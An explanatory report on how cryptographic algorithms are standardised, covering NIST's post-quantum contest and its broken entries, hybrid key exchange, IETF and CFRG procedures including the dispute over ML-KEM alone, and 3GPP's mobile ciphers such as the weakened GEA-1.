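His rule for unclear cases pushes the count the other way. The most important unclear case is Kyber, which NIST eventually chose as its main KEM. Kyber's own documentation estimates that attacking its smallest version, Kyber-512, would take between 2^135 and 2^165 gates, a range that includes the 2^143 threshold. NIST responded that access to memory adds "something like 20 to 40 bits" of security. In *NIST's criteria for attack-cost metrics*, a thread on the project's public forum, Bernstein (2023) pressed the agency on how it decides what resources an attack requires. John Preuß Mattsson, a cryptographer at Ericsson, replied in the wider argument that he saw "little reason at all" to worry about the practical security of ML-KEM-512, the standardised form of Kyber-512. They may both be right, because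 a scheme can miss a formal target by a few bits and still be far too hard for anyone to break.

Entrants could revise their schemes between rounds, but Bernstein judged each one as first submitted. Picnic therefore counts as broken, although its designers had a repaired version ready by round 2. He also ignored failures that revisions introduced. Vadim Lyubashevsky and Peter Schwabe broke a 2019 version of the signature scheme qTESLA, but it counts as unbroken because their attack doesn't work on the 2017 original.

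The entries NIST advanced were later broken at a higher rate than the pool it chose them from. NIST kept 10 of the 12 entries that were later broken, but only half of the 36 that weren't. Bernstein calculates that choosing 28 of the 48 at random would do this badly less than 1% of the time.

This seems too strong. About 4% of the time, a random choice of 28 designs would include at least 10 of the 12 that were later broken. The breaks also weren't independent, as Bernstein acknowledges. LAKE, LOCKER, Ouroboros-R and RQC rest on closely related mathematics, and the same improved attack broke all four. LEDAkem and LEDApkc are related designs that were broken together. If each cluster counts as one design, 6 of the 24 that advanced were later broken, compared with 2 of the 20 that NIST dropped. A gap that large would arise by chance almost one time in five. So the data don't really show that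 NIST chose worse than chance, but they also give no sign that its choices at that stage lowered the risk.

Bernstein offers two explanations for the gap, if it is real. NIST may have put more weight on speed than it admitted, or cryptanalysts may have spent more time on the entries that NIST kept, leaving weaknesses in the others undiscovered. Daniel Apon, who had worked on the project at NIST, disputed on the forum that standardization influences research in this way, writing that research "inevitably continues regardless of this or that standardization process". Bernstein thinks the rules do steer research. NIST set its minimum at the difficulty of breaking AES-128, and for nearly every entry the best attacks were closer to beating the non-quantum version of that target than the quantum one. Cryptanalysts therefore had more to gain from non-quantum attacks, and a promising quantum attack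 on lattice schemes went years without a concrete analysis of the resources it would need.

Bernstein is not neutral, since he helped design several entries, including Classic McEliece and SPHINCS+, neither of which has been broken. But he attached his data file to the paper, checked his list of early breaks against another researcher's, and explained each difference, so a sceptic can redo the count. He still gave the figure as "half" in November 2025, according to Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025).

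### SIKE and Rainbow

The two entries that were broken after month 36 had both come close to becoming standards. NIST named the signature scheme Rainbow one of seven finalists in 2020. In early 2022, Ward Beullens showed how to recover a Rainbow private key in 53 hours on a laptop, at the lowest proposed security level.

SIKE was a KEM based on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves that preserve the curves' arithmetic. If someone publishes two curves but keeps the map between them secret, finding the map seems very hard. SIKE was built from SIDH, a 2011 key exchange that relied on this difficulty. But for both sides to arrive at the same key, each also had to publish where its secret map sent certain points on the curve.

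NIST kept SIKE for round 4 in July 2022, calling it attractive because of its small keys and ciphertexts. Within about a month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered the secret map using the extra points in SIKE's public keys and a 1997 theorem about gluing two elliptic curves into a more complicated object. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently found a similar attack. Castryck and Decru's program broke the version meant to match AES-128 in about ten minutes on a single core. An improved attack later took 11 seconds to break the largest version, which was designed to need 2^256 operations to break. An older isogeny system seems unaffected.

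SIKE's record had seemed good. SIDH was eleven years old, SIKE had survived three rounds, and one advertisement had described it as "a decade unscathed". There had been warnings, but the theorem behind the attack came from a branch of algebraic geometry that few cryptographers followed. Larger parameters would not have helped, since the attack is fast at every size. A safety margin protects against gradual improvements in known attacks, but this attack used a new idea.

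### The state of the project in 2026

None of the four schemes that NIST chose in July 2022 has been broken. Three became standards in August 2024: ML-KEM (from Kyber) and the signature schemes ML-DSA (from Dilithium) and SLH-DSA (from SPHINCS+). The fourth, the signature scheme Falcon, is due to become FN-DSA. SandboxAQ's *A report from the Fifth PQC Standardization Conference* gave autumn 2024 as the expected date for a draft, but *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Regenscheid, 2026), a March 2026 update from NIST staff, still listed only the first three standards.

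The known attacks on ML-KEM, ML-DSA and Falcon keep improving, though slowly. All three schemes rest on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and an attacker must solve a problem such as finding an unusually short step between grid points. In *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to blog, 2026), Bernstein recalls that a 2010 paper estimated that solving a lattice problem of dimension 256 would take 2^150 operations. Many later papers each reduced that estimate by a few bits, and FrodoKEM, a cautious descendant of the 2010 design, now uses much larger dimensions. Papers in October and December 2025 claimed small speed-ups, and one from February 2026 claims to take a few bits off ML-KEM's security by exploiting its structure. These losses are minor for ML-KEM so far, but they would affect every lattice scheme at about the same time.

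NIST has tried to reduce this dependence. According to NIST, its first four choices are based on only two families of mathematical problems, lattices and hash functions. It ran round 4 largely to find a KEM that doesn't use lattices, and chose HQC, which relies on the difficulty of decoding error-correcting codes. NIST also opened a separate contest for more signature schemes. *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (NIST, 2026) reports that the field was cut from 14 to nine in May 2026.

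Ten weeks later, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on one of the nine, HAWK, a lattice signature scheme from a team that includes researchers at Leiden University. A researcher at the AI company developed the attack with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had used before, and it halves the scheme's effective key size. By Anthropic's account, a version meant to give 128-bit security would offer about 64 bits. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the published code recovers a key for the smaller HAWK-256 in under four hours on a 96-core server. The developers have reportedly withdrawn the scheme, just over 36 months after NIST's June 2023 deadline for the new signature entries.

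Anthropic's other result, on AES, was much less damaging. It made an attack on AES-128 reduced to seven of its ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster. Breaking the full cipher remains infeasible, and attackers can still break only seven rounds, the same number NIST knew about when it chose Rijndael.

### Backups and hybrids

If the selection process lets through even a few per cent of bad schemes, a standards body can limit the harm from a wrong choice as well as choose more carefully.

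One way is to standardise a backup. If each of two schemes has a 5% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.25%. Independence is difficult to achieve because schemes that share their mathematics can fall to the same attack, as four entries in Bernstein's study did. A second lattice scheme would therefore be a poor backup for ML-KEM, and HQC is a better one. SLH-DSA is a backup for ML-DSA, since its security rests only on hash functions, but it is less convenient because its shortest signatures take 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA.

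Some people want another option for signatures. In *Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"*, Heiser (2025) asked on NIST's forum whether there was a backup strategy. Mattsson replied that the backup was to keep using ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and he regarded the candidates in the new contest as future optimisations. After HAWK, it seems sensible not to count on any one candidate.

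A backup also leaves users exposed for a time, because engineers can switch to it only after someone publishes a break, and updating every system may take years. Even after they switch, an attacker can use the break to decrypt traffic recorded earlier. An attacker who found the break earlier and kept it secret could already have been reading the traffic.

A hybrid closes much of this gap by using two schemes at once. When a browser sets up a hybrid TLS connection, it runs an elliptic-curve key exchange alongside ML-KEM, and the browser and server derive the session key from both secrets. An attacker who learns only one of the secrets can't compute the key. With the usual choices, the elliptic-curve part adds only 32 bytes in each direction to the thousand or more that ML-KEM sends. According to Regenscheid, hybrid key exchange is already widely used in TLS 1.3.

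Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web connections in 2019, paired with an elliptic-curve exchange. Anyone who recorded that traffic and later ran the 2022 attack on SIKE would still have had to break the elliptic-curve exchange to read it.

Hybrids also protect against faulty software, which Bernstein's 69-entry study leaves out. According to the cr.yp.to blog, the reference code for Kyber has needed three rounds of emergency patches for timing leaks. Most ML-KEM libraries have had to fix one of these leaks, known as KyberSlash. The leaks put users' keys at risk even though the ML-KEM specification was not at fault. Bernstein compares the elliptic-curve layer of a hybrid to a seatbelt. Not everyone agrees that it is worth keeping, and the IETF has been arguing over whether to publish a version of TLS key exchange that uses ML-KEM alone.

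A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve half of a hybrid scheme, leaving only the post-quantum half to protect the traffic. If ML-KEM had also been broken by then, recorded hybrid traffic would be readable. Users with secrets that must last for decades could combine two post-quantum schemes from different families, such as ML-KEM and Classic McEliece, but the public key would exceed 260,000 bytes.

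Signatures are less exposed to this problem, because a browser checks a server's signature when it connects, and forging that signature ten years later achieves nothing. For most signatures, a backup that engineers can switch to quickly may be enough. But manufacturers of devices such as satellites and car components sometimes fix the verification key and algorithm in hardware that nobody can update, and those devices need either a hybrid or a very conservative scheme from the start.

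## Internet protocols: IETF working groups and the Crypto Forum Research Group

A hybrid key exchange protects web traffic only if the browser and the server run it exactly the same way. For TLS, an IETF working group writes the specification that both follow.

### From a draft to a code point

Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless the author renews it. A draft that becomes an IETF standard normally passes through seven stages.

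| Stage | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual draft | The author | The author posts a text and looks for support |
| Adoption call | Working group chairs | Participants discuss whether the group should take the text over |
| Working-group drafts | The group, by rough consensus | Participants revise the text, with the author as editor |
| Working-group last call | Working group chairs | Participants raise their remaining objections |
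| IETF-wide last call | Steering group | Anyone may comment, usually for two weeks |
| Steering-group review | Steering group | Area directors ballot on the text |
| Publication | IANA and the RFC Editor | IANA records the numbers, and the editor issues the RFC |

The steering group, the IESG, consists of the IETF's area directors, each of whom oversees several working groups. IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, keeps the public lists of numbers that protocols rely on.

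The hybrid key exchange that browsers now use has been through all seven stages. According to the log in the IETF's *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3* (2026), the IESG approved it on June 18, 2026. The RFC, *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026), followed in August. It defines three hybrids but recommends only X25519MLKEM768, which combines ML-KEM with X25519, an elliptic-curve key exchange. The IESG reported that the main controversy had been which of the three to recommend.

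Most of the text specifies byte formats. The browser sends 1,216 bytes, 1,184 for ML-KEM and 32 for X25519, and the server replies with 1,120. Each side then joins the two 32-byte secrets and feeds the result into TLS's key derivation. Although the hybrid's name lists X25519 first, the ML-KEM secret goes first because NIST accepts a key made from two secrets if the first comes from an approved scheme in a certified implementation. ML-KEM is approved and X25519 is not, so this order lets federal agencies use the hybrid.

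The browser and server also need a way to refer to the option. Each key exchange has a code point, a two-byte number in IANA's registry, and X25519MLKEM768's is 4588. The browser sends the numbers it supports, and the server picks one.

A code point doesn't require an RFC. Wouters (2024), in *Current practices for new cryptography at the IETF*, explains that the IETF makes most code points easy to get because it wants people to experiment. It also prefers that experimenters use drafts rather than RFCs, because outsiders often mistake any RFC for a standard the IETF has accepted. Chrome was using X25519MLKEM768 by default in late 2024, nearly two years before its RFC.

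### What the research group contributes

Working groups rarely design primitives. They usually cite a specification from elsewhere, as the hybrid RFC cites NIST's standard for ML-KEM. When no good specification exists, they can turn to the CFRG for one.

Because the CFRG belongs to a research body, the IRTF, it can publish only informational or experimental RFCs. Its documents don't go through an IETF-wide last call, and the IESG checks them only for conflict with the IETF's own work. A CFRG document becomes binding when a standard cites it as a normative reference, because implementers must then follow it to comply with the standard. The IESG has to approve this citation, which it calls a downward reference, since it makes the standard depend on a document of lower status.

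The CFRG's process is deliberately slow. Its guidance allows about a month for the group's last call and another for a write-up. The IRTF's chair and steering group then review the document, the IESG checks it, and editing takes a couple of months. Even without a queue, a finished document typically takes half a year or more to become an RFC.

A document can't leave the CFRG's last call without at least one review from the Crypto Review Panel, which the group set up in 2016. The panel had ten members in July 2026, according to the CFRG's *Crypto Forum Research Group Research Group Status*. It also reviews documents from the IETF's security area and from independent authors. Its reviews are public and advisory, so a working group can overrule them.

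Panel members only assess existing research for a review, so they can report that a proof is missing, but somebody else has to write it. In *CFRG*, the group's chairs, Melnikov, Smyshlyaev and Sullivan, call the resulting wait a "pain point" for people who want faster answers. They also compare the CFRG with ISO, the international standards organisation, which expects a mechanism to have been a national standard for at least three years. The CFRG welcomes new mechanisms if researchers have studied them well and engineers want them.

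### Curve25519: ten years from paper to RFC

In an elliptic-curve key exchange, Alice and Bob start from a public point G on a curve. Alice picks a secret number a and sends aG, and Bob picks a secret number b and sends bG. Both can compute abG, but an eavesdropper would have to work out a or b, which takes about 2^128 operations on a well-chosen 256-bit curve.

Bernstein published Curve25519 in 2006. The curve is y² = x³ + 486662x² + x, with arithmetic modulo the prime 2^255 − 19, which is fast on computers. He chose it to give programmers fewer chances to make mistakes. A public key is any 32-byte string, so a program doesn't have to check that a received point is on the curve. The older NIST curves need that check, and in 2015 researchers extracted private keys from TLS libraries that left it out. His algorithm also avoids any branch or memory address that depends on the secret, which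 prevents leaks like the one that affected AES software.

He also explained the unusual constant. Only three small values met his security conditions, and he rejected the two smallest because each raised the question of how standards should handle one extremely unlikely key. He wrote that discussing this question would be harder than switching to another number.

Programmers adopted Curve25519 years before any standards body did. The SSH remote-login protocol lets anyone define an option under a private name that includes a domain. OpenSSH's developers used such a name for Curve25519 and made it their default in January 2014, six years before an RFC gave it an official SSH name.

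After reports about the NSA in 2013 led people to distrust curves whose constants had no explanation, the TLS working group asked the CFRG for new curves. The CFRG argued for most of 2014 and 2015, largely about speed and about how to generate a curve so that nobody could have chosen it for a hidden purpose. Microsoft researchers had proposed rival curves. The CFRG settled on Curve25519 and, for a higher security level, Mike Hamburg's Curve448, which it published in RFC 7748 in January 2016.

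RFC 7748 fills in details that papers leave open. It fixes the byte order and requires programs to ignore the one unused bit of a received key. It also includes a procedure for regenerating the curve's constant and a set of test values, including the result of running the function a million times in a row. A few degenerate public keys force the shared secret to zero regardless of the other side's private key. RFC 7748 leaves it to each protocol to decide whether programs must check for this, and TLS 1.3 requires the check.

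The curve needed no repairs during those ten years, but no working group wanted it. Once one did, the CFRG took less than two years to specify it. Citing Curve25519 has since become routine. The 2026 hybrid RFC cites RFC 7748 as a normative reference, so this informational document specifies half of the key exchange that the IETF recommends.

### Choosing a password protocol

When someone logs in to a website, the browser normally sends the password itself through the encrypted connection, and a fake or compromised server can read it. Password-authenticated key exchange (PAKE) avoids this by letting two parties who share only a password use it to agree on a strong key. An eavesdropper learns nothing that helps test guesses, and an active attacker can test only one guess per attempt.

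PAKEs had already caused the CFRG trouble. In December 2013 the protocol designer Trevor Perrin asked for the removal of one of its chairs, an NSA employee, partly over his handling of a PAKE called Dragonfly. The CFRG published Dragonfly in 2015 anyway, and a variant went into the Wi-Fi security standard WPA3. In 2019 Mathy Vanhoef and Eyal Ronen showed that in some implementations the processing time depended on the password, which let a nearby attacker narrow it down.

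The CFRG had published requirements for PAKEs in 2017, and in 2019 it opened a selection process. It had eight candidates of two kinds:

- In a balanced PAKE, both sides store the same secret, as two devices do during pairing. The candidates were CPace, J-PAKE, SPAKE2 and SPEKE.
- In an augmented PAKE, the server stores only a value derived from the password, so someone who steals its database still has to guess each password before logging in as a user. The candidates were AuCPace, BSPAKE, OPAQUE and VTBPEKE.

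Members of the Crypto Review Panel and other volunteers reviewed the candidates' proofs, speed, patents and ease of safe implementation. The CFRG shortlisted CPace, SPAKE2, AuCPace and OPAQUE, and chose CPace and OPAQUE in March 2020.

CPace is simpler than SPAKE2. Both sides hash the password to a point P on a curve and run a Diffie-Hellman exchange from P, sending aP and bP and computing abP. An attacker who guesses the wrong password starts from the wrong point and ends with a useless key. SPAKE2 instead hides its messages with two fixed public points, and anyone who knew how those points were related to the curve's base point could test many password guesses after a single run of the protocol. Nobody is known to have that knowledge, but CPace avoids the risk because it has no such fixed points.

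OPAQUE works in four steps:

1. The client turns the password into a curve point and multiplies it by a random number, which hides it.
2. The server multiplies the result by a secret number that it keeps for that user.
3. The client removes its random number and uses what remains to recover its own long-term private key.
4. The two sides run an ordinary authenticated key exchange.

The server never sees the password. An attacker can't prepare a table of guesses before stealing the database, because the table would depend on the server's secret number.

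The review also drew attention to a property that nobody had asked for in advance. Large quantum computers would break all the candidates, but some candidates would force the attacker to run a separate quantum computation for every password guess. Participants called this property "quantum annoying", and Edward Eaton and Douglas Stebila later proved that a version of CPace has it.

The CFRG took about a year to select OPAQUE and CPace, but writing the specifications took far longer. OPAQUE depended on two other unfinished CFRG documents and became an RFC only in July 2025. CPace was on its twenty-first working-group draft in July 2026 and still waiting for the IRTF's chair. SPAKE2, which lost, became an RFC before either of them, in 2023, though without the usual statement that it represents the group's consensus. The CFRG is already discussing post-quantum replacements.

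### TLS 1.3: analysis before release

The CFRG examines components, but a protocol built from sound components can still fail, as earlier versions of TLS often did. In a 2016 paper on the standardisation of TLS, Kenneth Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe describe a cycle in which the working group designed and released a version, researchers broke it, and the group patched it. Paterson was chairing the CFRG at the time and had found some of the attacks.

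Older versions of TLS let the browser choose a secret and encrypt it with the server's RSA key. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that if a server reacts differently to badly formatted messages, an attacker can send it many altered copies of a recorded message and gradually work out the secret. The designers kept the RSA method and told servers to hide the difference. Almost twenty years later, in 2017, Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that a variant of the attack still worked on 27 of the 100 most popular websites.

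The TLS working group dropped RSA key exchange from TLS 1.3 and also changed the order of work so that analysis came before the standard was final. It produced 28 drafts between April 2014 and August 2018, and academics analysed them as they appeared. Some wrote reduction proofs. Others used software that assumes the primitives are perfect and the attacker fully controls the network, then searches for any sequence of messages that violates a stated goal. For example, one goal is that if a server authenticates a client as Alice, then Alice took part in that connection.

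Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and van der Merwe applied this method to the tenth draft in 2016. The core of the protocol held up, but they found an attack on a planned feature for clients to prove their identity late in a resumed connection. An attacker whom the client had contacted could open a second connection to a real server and make the data the client signed identical in both, so the server would accept the signature the client had made for the attacker. The working group changed what the client signs, and no user was exposed. Under the old cycle, the feature would probably have shipped before this analysis. The group also held off finishing the protocol while researchers at a February 2016 workshop discussed whether it was ready.

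Paterson and van der Merwe attribute the change partly to better tools and partly to incentives. An academic who finds an attack on a released protocol gets a famous paper, while one who finds an attack on a draft can also get the text changed. This worked because researchers thought TLS was important enough to study for four years, and few other protocols are likely to get that much attention.

Formal analysis covers only the situations it models. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described a case the earlier proofs had left out, in which two devices share a key and either may act as client or server. An attacker can send a device's messages back to it, so that it connects to itself instead of its partner without detecting the error. Formal analysis also couldn't predict that some network equipment would block the new handshake, which the group had to disguise as a TLS 1.2 message.

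### The dispute over ML-KEM alone

Formal analysis can't establish whether a primitive will be broken, and that question has divided the TLS working group since 2025. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) defines three options that use ML-KEM alone to establish the shared secret, with no elliptic-curve exchange as a hedge in case ML-KEM is broken.

Her February 2026 draft argued for this on the grounds that some regulations call for post-quantum key exchange on its own, and some users want smaller keys, less computation or a simpler design. The size saving is only 32 bytes per message, and regulation matters more. The NSA's requirements for national security systems specify ML-KEM without a second scheme, and firms that sell to the US government want an option that matches. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, reports that two other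 bodies, O-RAN and IEEE 802.11, supported publication, and that 3GPP asked for stable references for its own post-quantum work. Ivezic, who runs a quantum-security consultancy, adds that the code points already exist and products use them.

Supporters also point to the burden of changing twice. If quantum computers eventually make the elliptic-curve half of a hybrid useless, everyone will have to move again. One participant in the mailing-list thread *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* complained that opponents ignore this.

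Bernstein leads the opposition. Besides the record of broken schemes and faulty software, he points to a gap in Kyber's security proof. The proof shows that breaking Kyber would mean solving a lattice problem, but it is loose, so Kyber could be many bits weaker than the problem. On the cr.yp.to blog, he describes exploiting a similar gap in FrodoKEM. If people send 2^40 messages to one public key of its original smallest version, a large attack feasible today can decrypt one of them. FrodoKEM's designers then revised the scheme. Nobody has shown a similar attack on ML-KEM.

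Bernstein also objects to publishing the draft, arguing that corporate buyers will read any RFC as an endorsement. In *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid* (2026), he adds that the draft violates the working group's charter and an IETF policy that treats mass surveillance as an attack on the internet.

Paul Wouters, the area director responsible for TLS when the dispute began, replied in April 2025 that nobody had shown a flaw in ML-KEM alone, and that people who prefer hybrids can keep using them. That is true, but it doesn't answer an argument about unknown flaws. On the narrower technical question, the opponents have the better case, because 32 extra bytes are well worth sending to guard against even a 1% chance of failure. The IETF seems to agree, since it recommends the hybrid. The supporters' strongest argument is that people who are going to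 use ML-KEM alone should have a careful specification to follow.

The main question is therefore whether an RFC amounts to an endorsement. Wouters had warned in 2024 that outsiders see it as one. The IETF responds by publishing the document as informational and marking its code points "N" for not recommended. The registry defines N to mean that an option "has not been evaluated by the IETF" and that no consensus exists on its suitability. The label is odd for a text the working group had argued over for more than a year, and a purchasing manager is unlikely to look it up.

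Some of the argument did improve the text. In ML-KEM the server encrypts a random value that the browser recovers exactly. Jacob Appelbaum pointed out that this exposes raw output from the server's random-number generator to the browser, which could be dangerous if the generator is weak. Kyber's designers had hashed the value first as a precaution, and NIST removed that step because its standard requires an approved generator. Connolly's draft and the hybrid RFC now warn implementers about the problem.

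The procedural fight ran alongside the technical one:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Chairs declare consensus to adopt the draft, and Bernstein complains the same day |
| October 2025 | IESG denies two appeals |
| December 2025 | First last call ends without consensus to publish |
| February–March 2026 | Second last call ends with a list of changes for the author |
| June 2026 | Internet Architecture Board (IAB), the last stage of appeal on this question, denies another appeal |
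| July 2026 | Third last call ends, and chairs declare rough consensus |
| August 2026 | IETF-wide last call closes |

Much of the early dispute concerned procedure rather than cryptography. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG said that Bernstein's complaint contained language refusing rights the IETF requires from every contributor, so it declined to rule on the adoption and told him to file again. After his next appeal, a review requested by the IESG supported the chairs' decision. The IAB later found that the chairs had acted within their discretion, but criticised how the area director had first characterised the adoption call.

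The chairs' judgment in July is harder to assess. More people supported publication than opposed it. According to Ivezic, the chairs put support among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise at "roughly 7/10". A European Commission official, Fabiana Da Pieve, asked how the chairs had counted, and they declined to release further analysis. Bernstein, who had counted 22 objectors in the February round alone, wanted the chairs to publish a quorum, a threshold and every vote.

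The IETF's rules don't require any of that, and with good reason, since campaigners on both sides had been recruiting newcomers to post opinions. But rough consensus requires the group to answer objections, and a percentage doesn't show whether it did. Tanja Lange, a cryptographer who often works with Bernstein, wrote two days before the last call closed that the group had addressed none of her concerns. Ivezic thinks the decision to publish was defensible but the secrecy about the count was not. That seems right, because the chairs introduced the percentage themselves and outsiders can't check it.

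Melnikov, a CFRG chair, reviewed the text for the IETF's security directorate and rated it "Ready". By mid-October 2026 the eleventh working-group draft was in the RFC Editor's queue, which normally means the IESG has approved it. An informational RFC should follow unless a late appeal stops it.

### A proposal for two lanes

In March 2026, Nick Sullivan, another CFRG chair, proposed a clearer division of work in *Two-Lane Publication Model for Cryptographic Mechanisms*. He describes two recurring problems. Working groups that find the CFRG too slow sometimes invent their own ways of deriving keys, without proofs or outside review. Others discover during the IETF-wide last call that their text needs a cryptographic review, which adds months and forces a hurried redesign.

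He would have the CFRG, or an outside body such as NIST, define the mechanism in one document, with its mathematics, security analysis and test values. A working group would then write a short standard, typically 5 to 15 pages, covering only message formats, code points and negotiation for one protocol. The protocol could change without a new analysis of the cryptography, and several protocols could cite the same mechanism.

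Sullivan suggests that when three or more kinds of protocol need a mechanism, a temporary working group should republish it as a full standard within 12 to 18 months and then close. The group's charter would forbid it from redesigning the mechanism. He models this on the group that the IETF created in 2025 for HPKE, a CFRG method for encrypting data to a public key. He suggests the signature scheme EdDSA as a candidate, because its CFRG specification allows two slightly different verification checks, and a specially made signature can pass one and fail the other.

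When NIST has already specified a scheme, the CFRG would study whether and under what conditions it suits internet protocols, without writing a second specification. In July 2026 it began discussing such guidance for post-quantum KEMs, including ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece. If that guidance had existed in early 2025, the TLS group could have started from an expert account of the risks of using ML-KEM alone. It would still have had to decide whether to publish, because under Sullivan's plan the working groups and area directors keep full discretion.

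The proposal was an individual draft with no formal standing, and its first version was due to expire on September 3, 2026. It would also add to the workload of the CFRG, which already had five documents in last call in July.

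## Mobile networks: 3GPP and the algorithms it requires

The CFRG relies on volunteers, and a working group may wait years for a new primitive. For mobile networks, 3GPP instead commissions its radio ciphers from a small group of experts and requires manufacturers to build them into phones and base stations. The early ciphers were secret, and attackers could break several of them easily. Since 3G, 3GPP has published its designs, and nobody has shown a practical attack on them.

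### How 3GPP orders an algorithm

3GPP issues its specifications in numbered releases. *The evolution of cryptography in mobile networks*, a summary by Ericsson, a manufacturer that helps write the specifications, puts the interval between releases at about 18 months. In the specifications, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. When SA3, the working group that handles security, needs a cipher, it usually asks ETSI SAGE, a closed group whose members ETSI appoints.

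The requesting committee specifies what the algorithm must do, how fast it must run, whether companies must be able to export it, and whether ETSI should publish it. SAGE then designs the algorithm and delivers it with a report on the work. SA3 makes the final decision for 3GPP.

SA3 explained its reasons for using this route in 3GPP's *Criteria for cryptographic algorithm design process* (1999). The planned 3G networks needed one algorithm to encrypt traffic and another to detect tampering with signalling, the control messages between phone and network. Both had to be ready by December 1999, about six months after 3GPP approved the document. SA3 compared three ways to get them:

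| Route | Time SA3 expected | Public trust | Assurance of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt an existing public algorithm | At most 6 months | Good | Good |
| Open call for designs | At least 6 months to collect designs, then 2–3 months to choose, or a year or more with public scrutiny | Good | Good |
| Commission experts | 3–4 months to design, 2–3 to evaluate | Poor to neutral, depending on the evaluation | Neutral, depending on the evaluation |

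NIST took 37 months to go from calling for AES candidates to choosing one, so a similar open call would have missed the deadline. SA3 concluded that commissioning the algorithms was the "only viable solution", with SAGE designing them and separate experts evaluating them.

That doesn't quite follow from SA3's own estimates, since adopting a public algorithm would have taken no longer. SA3 assumed that a cipher designed for the purpose would perform better, especially in hardware. In the end, SAGE slightly modified an existing block cipher, MISTY, to make its first 3G cipher, KASUMI.

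SA3 also recommended publishing the algorithms once the experts had evaluated them. It had seen that an algorithm is hard to keep secret when so many devices contain it, and it expected trust to suffer badly if someone then found a flaw. Competition was another reason, since an American standards committee was already asking for open designs. The one drawback SA3 saw was that researchers might publish attacks of only theoretical interest.

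SA3 didn't settle who would bear any liability if criminals broke the algorithm and customers lost money. It thought that whoever commissioned a design was responsible in principle, but might pass some of the liability to the designers by contract.

### The secret ciphers

SA3 was writing with the record of GSM, the second generation of mobile networks (2G), in mind. GSM was the first mass-market communication system to use cryptography. Its main cipher, A5/1, came from an expert group that existed before SAGE. When networks outside Europe wanted GSM, governments would not always allow the export of A5/1, so SAGE designed a weaker alternative, A5/2. Ericsson gives A5/2's intended strength as 40 bits, although its key is 64 bits long.

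The algorithms that produced the keys were weak too. GSM lets each operator choose its own, because only the operator's SIM cards and servers need to agree on one. The industry offered an example called COMP128, whose first two versions set ten bits of every 64-bit key to zero, leaving 54 bits for an attacker to guess.

According to Ericsson, academics reverse-engineered all of these secret designs nearly a decade after their development. Researchers broke COMP128 in 1998 and A5/2 in 2003. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, says in its *Security Algorithm Deployment Guidance* (2022) that A5/2 "provides no protection at all".

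A broken cipher can also endanger users who normally have a better one. GSM uses the same key for A5/1 and A5/2, so an attacker with a fake base station can tell a phone to switch to A5/2, recover the key, and decrypt traffic that the phone had encrypted with A5/1. Phones that supported A5/2 would remain vulnerable even if networks stopped choosing it, so the industry agreed in 2006 to remove it from phones.

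The most troubling case was GEA-1, a cipher with a 64-bit key for GPRS, GSM's mobile data service. SAGE designed it in 1998 on a budget of 429 person-days, and six organisations took part. No full outside analysis appeared until 2021, when Beierle, Derbez and colleagues published *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*. They worked from a description that an anonymous source had given them, and confirmed its accuracy by testing it against commercial phones.

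GEA-1 is a stream cipher. It generates a long string of bits, the keystream, and XORs it with the message, so an attacker who can guess part of a message learns the corresponding part of the keystream. The cipher keeps its state in three registers, A, B and C, of 31, 32 and 33 bits. To start, it mixes the key with a public counter into a 64-bit string and feeds that string into all three registers, starting at a different position in the string for each. To make each keystream bit, it puts seven bits from each register through a nonlinear function and XORs the three results.

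A and C hold 64 bits between them, so they should be able to start in close to 2^64 different states. Beierle and colleagues found that they can start in only 2^40. Their attack uses this as follows:

1. In advance, the attacker builds a sorted table, 44.5 GiB in size, of the output that register B can produce.
2. For each of the 2^40 joint states of A and C, the attacker computes their combined output and XORs it with the known keystream, which gives the output B must have produced.
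3. The attacker looks that output up in the table. A match reveals the state of all three registers and, from it, the session key.

The attack needs only 65 bits of known keystream and takes about 17 million times less work than trying every 64-bit key. In the year that SAGE designed GEA-1, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's DES machine was testing 90 billion keys a second. A machine that ran GEA-1 at the same rate would have finished the attack in about 12 seconds.

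There are good reasons to think the designers did this on purpose. Beierle and colleagues generated a million random alternatives for registers A and C, and none came close to losing as much strength. According to SAGE's report on the design, the algorithm had to be "generally exportable". A 1998 French decree relaxed some controls, though not export controls, on cryptography whose keys an attacker could search in 2^40 trials, which is exactly GEA-1's real strength. *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Amzaleg and Dinur, 2022) also describes the weakness as presumably intentional. The evidence is circumstantial, since nobody on the design team has publicly explained the weakness, but it is very unlikely to have arisen by chance.

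SAGE's evaluators had reported that GEA-1 provided adequate security against eavesdropping. That may have been true by the standards of the export rules, but operators and their customers saw a 64-bit key and had no way to learn that it provided only 40 bits of security. Anyone who obtained the design and studied the registers could exploit the weakness, whereas a true backdoor would require a secret key held by the designers.

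GEA-2 followed about a year later, after governments had relaxed export controls. It has a fourth register and shows no sign of a planted weakness. Beierle and colleagues still broke it with about 2^45 operations, but their attack needs 1,600 bytes of known keystream from a single frame, which is much harder to get.

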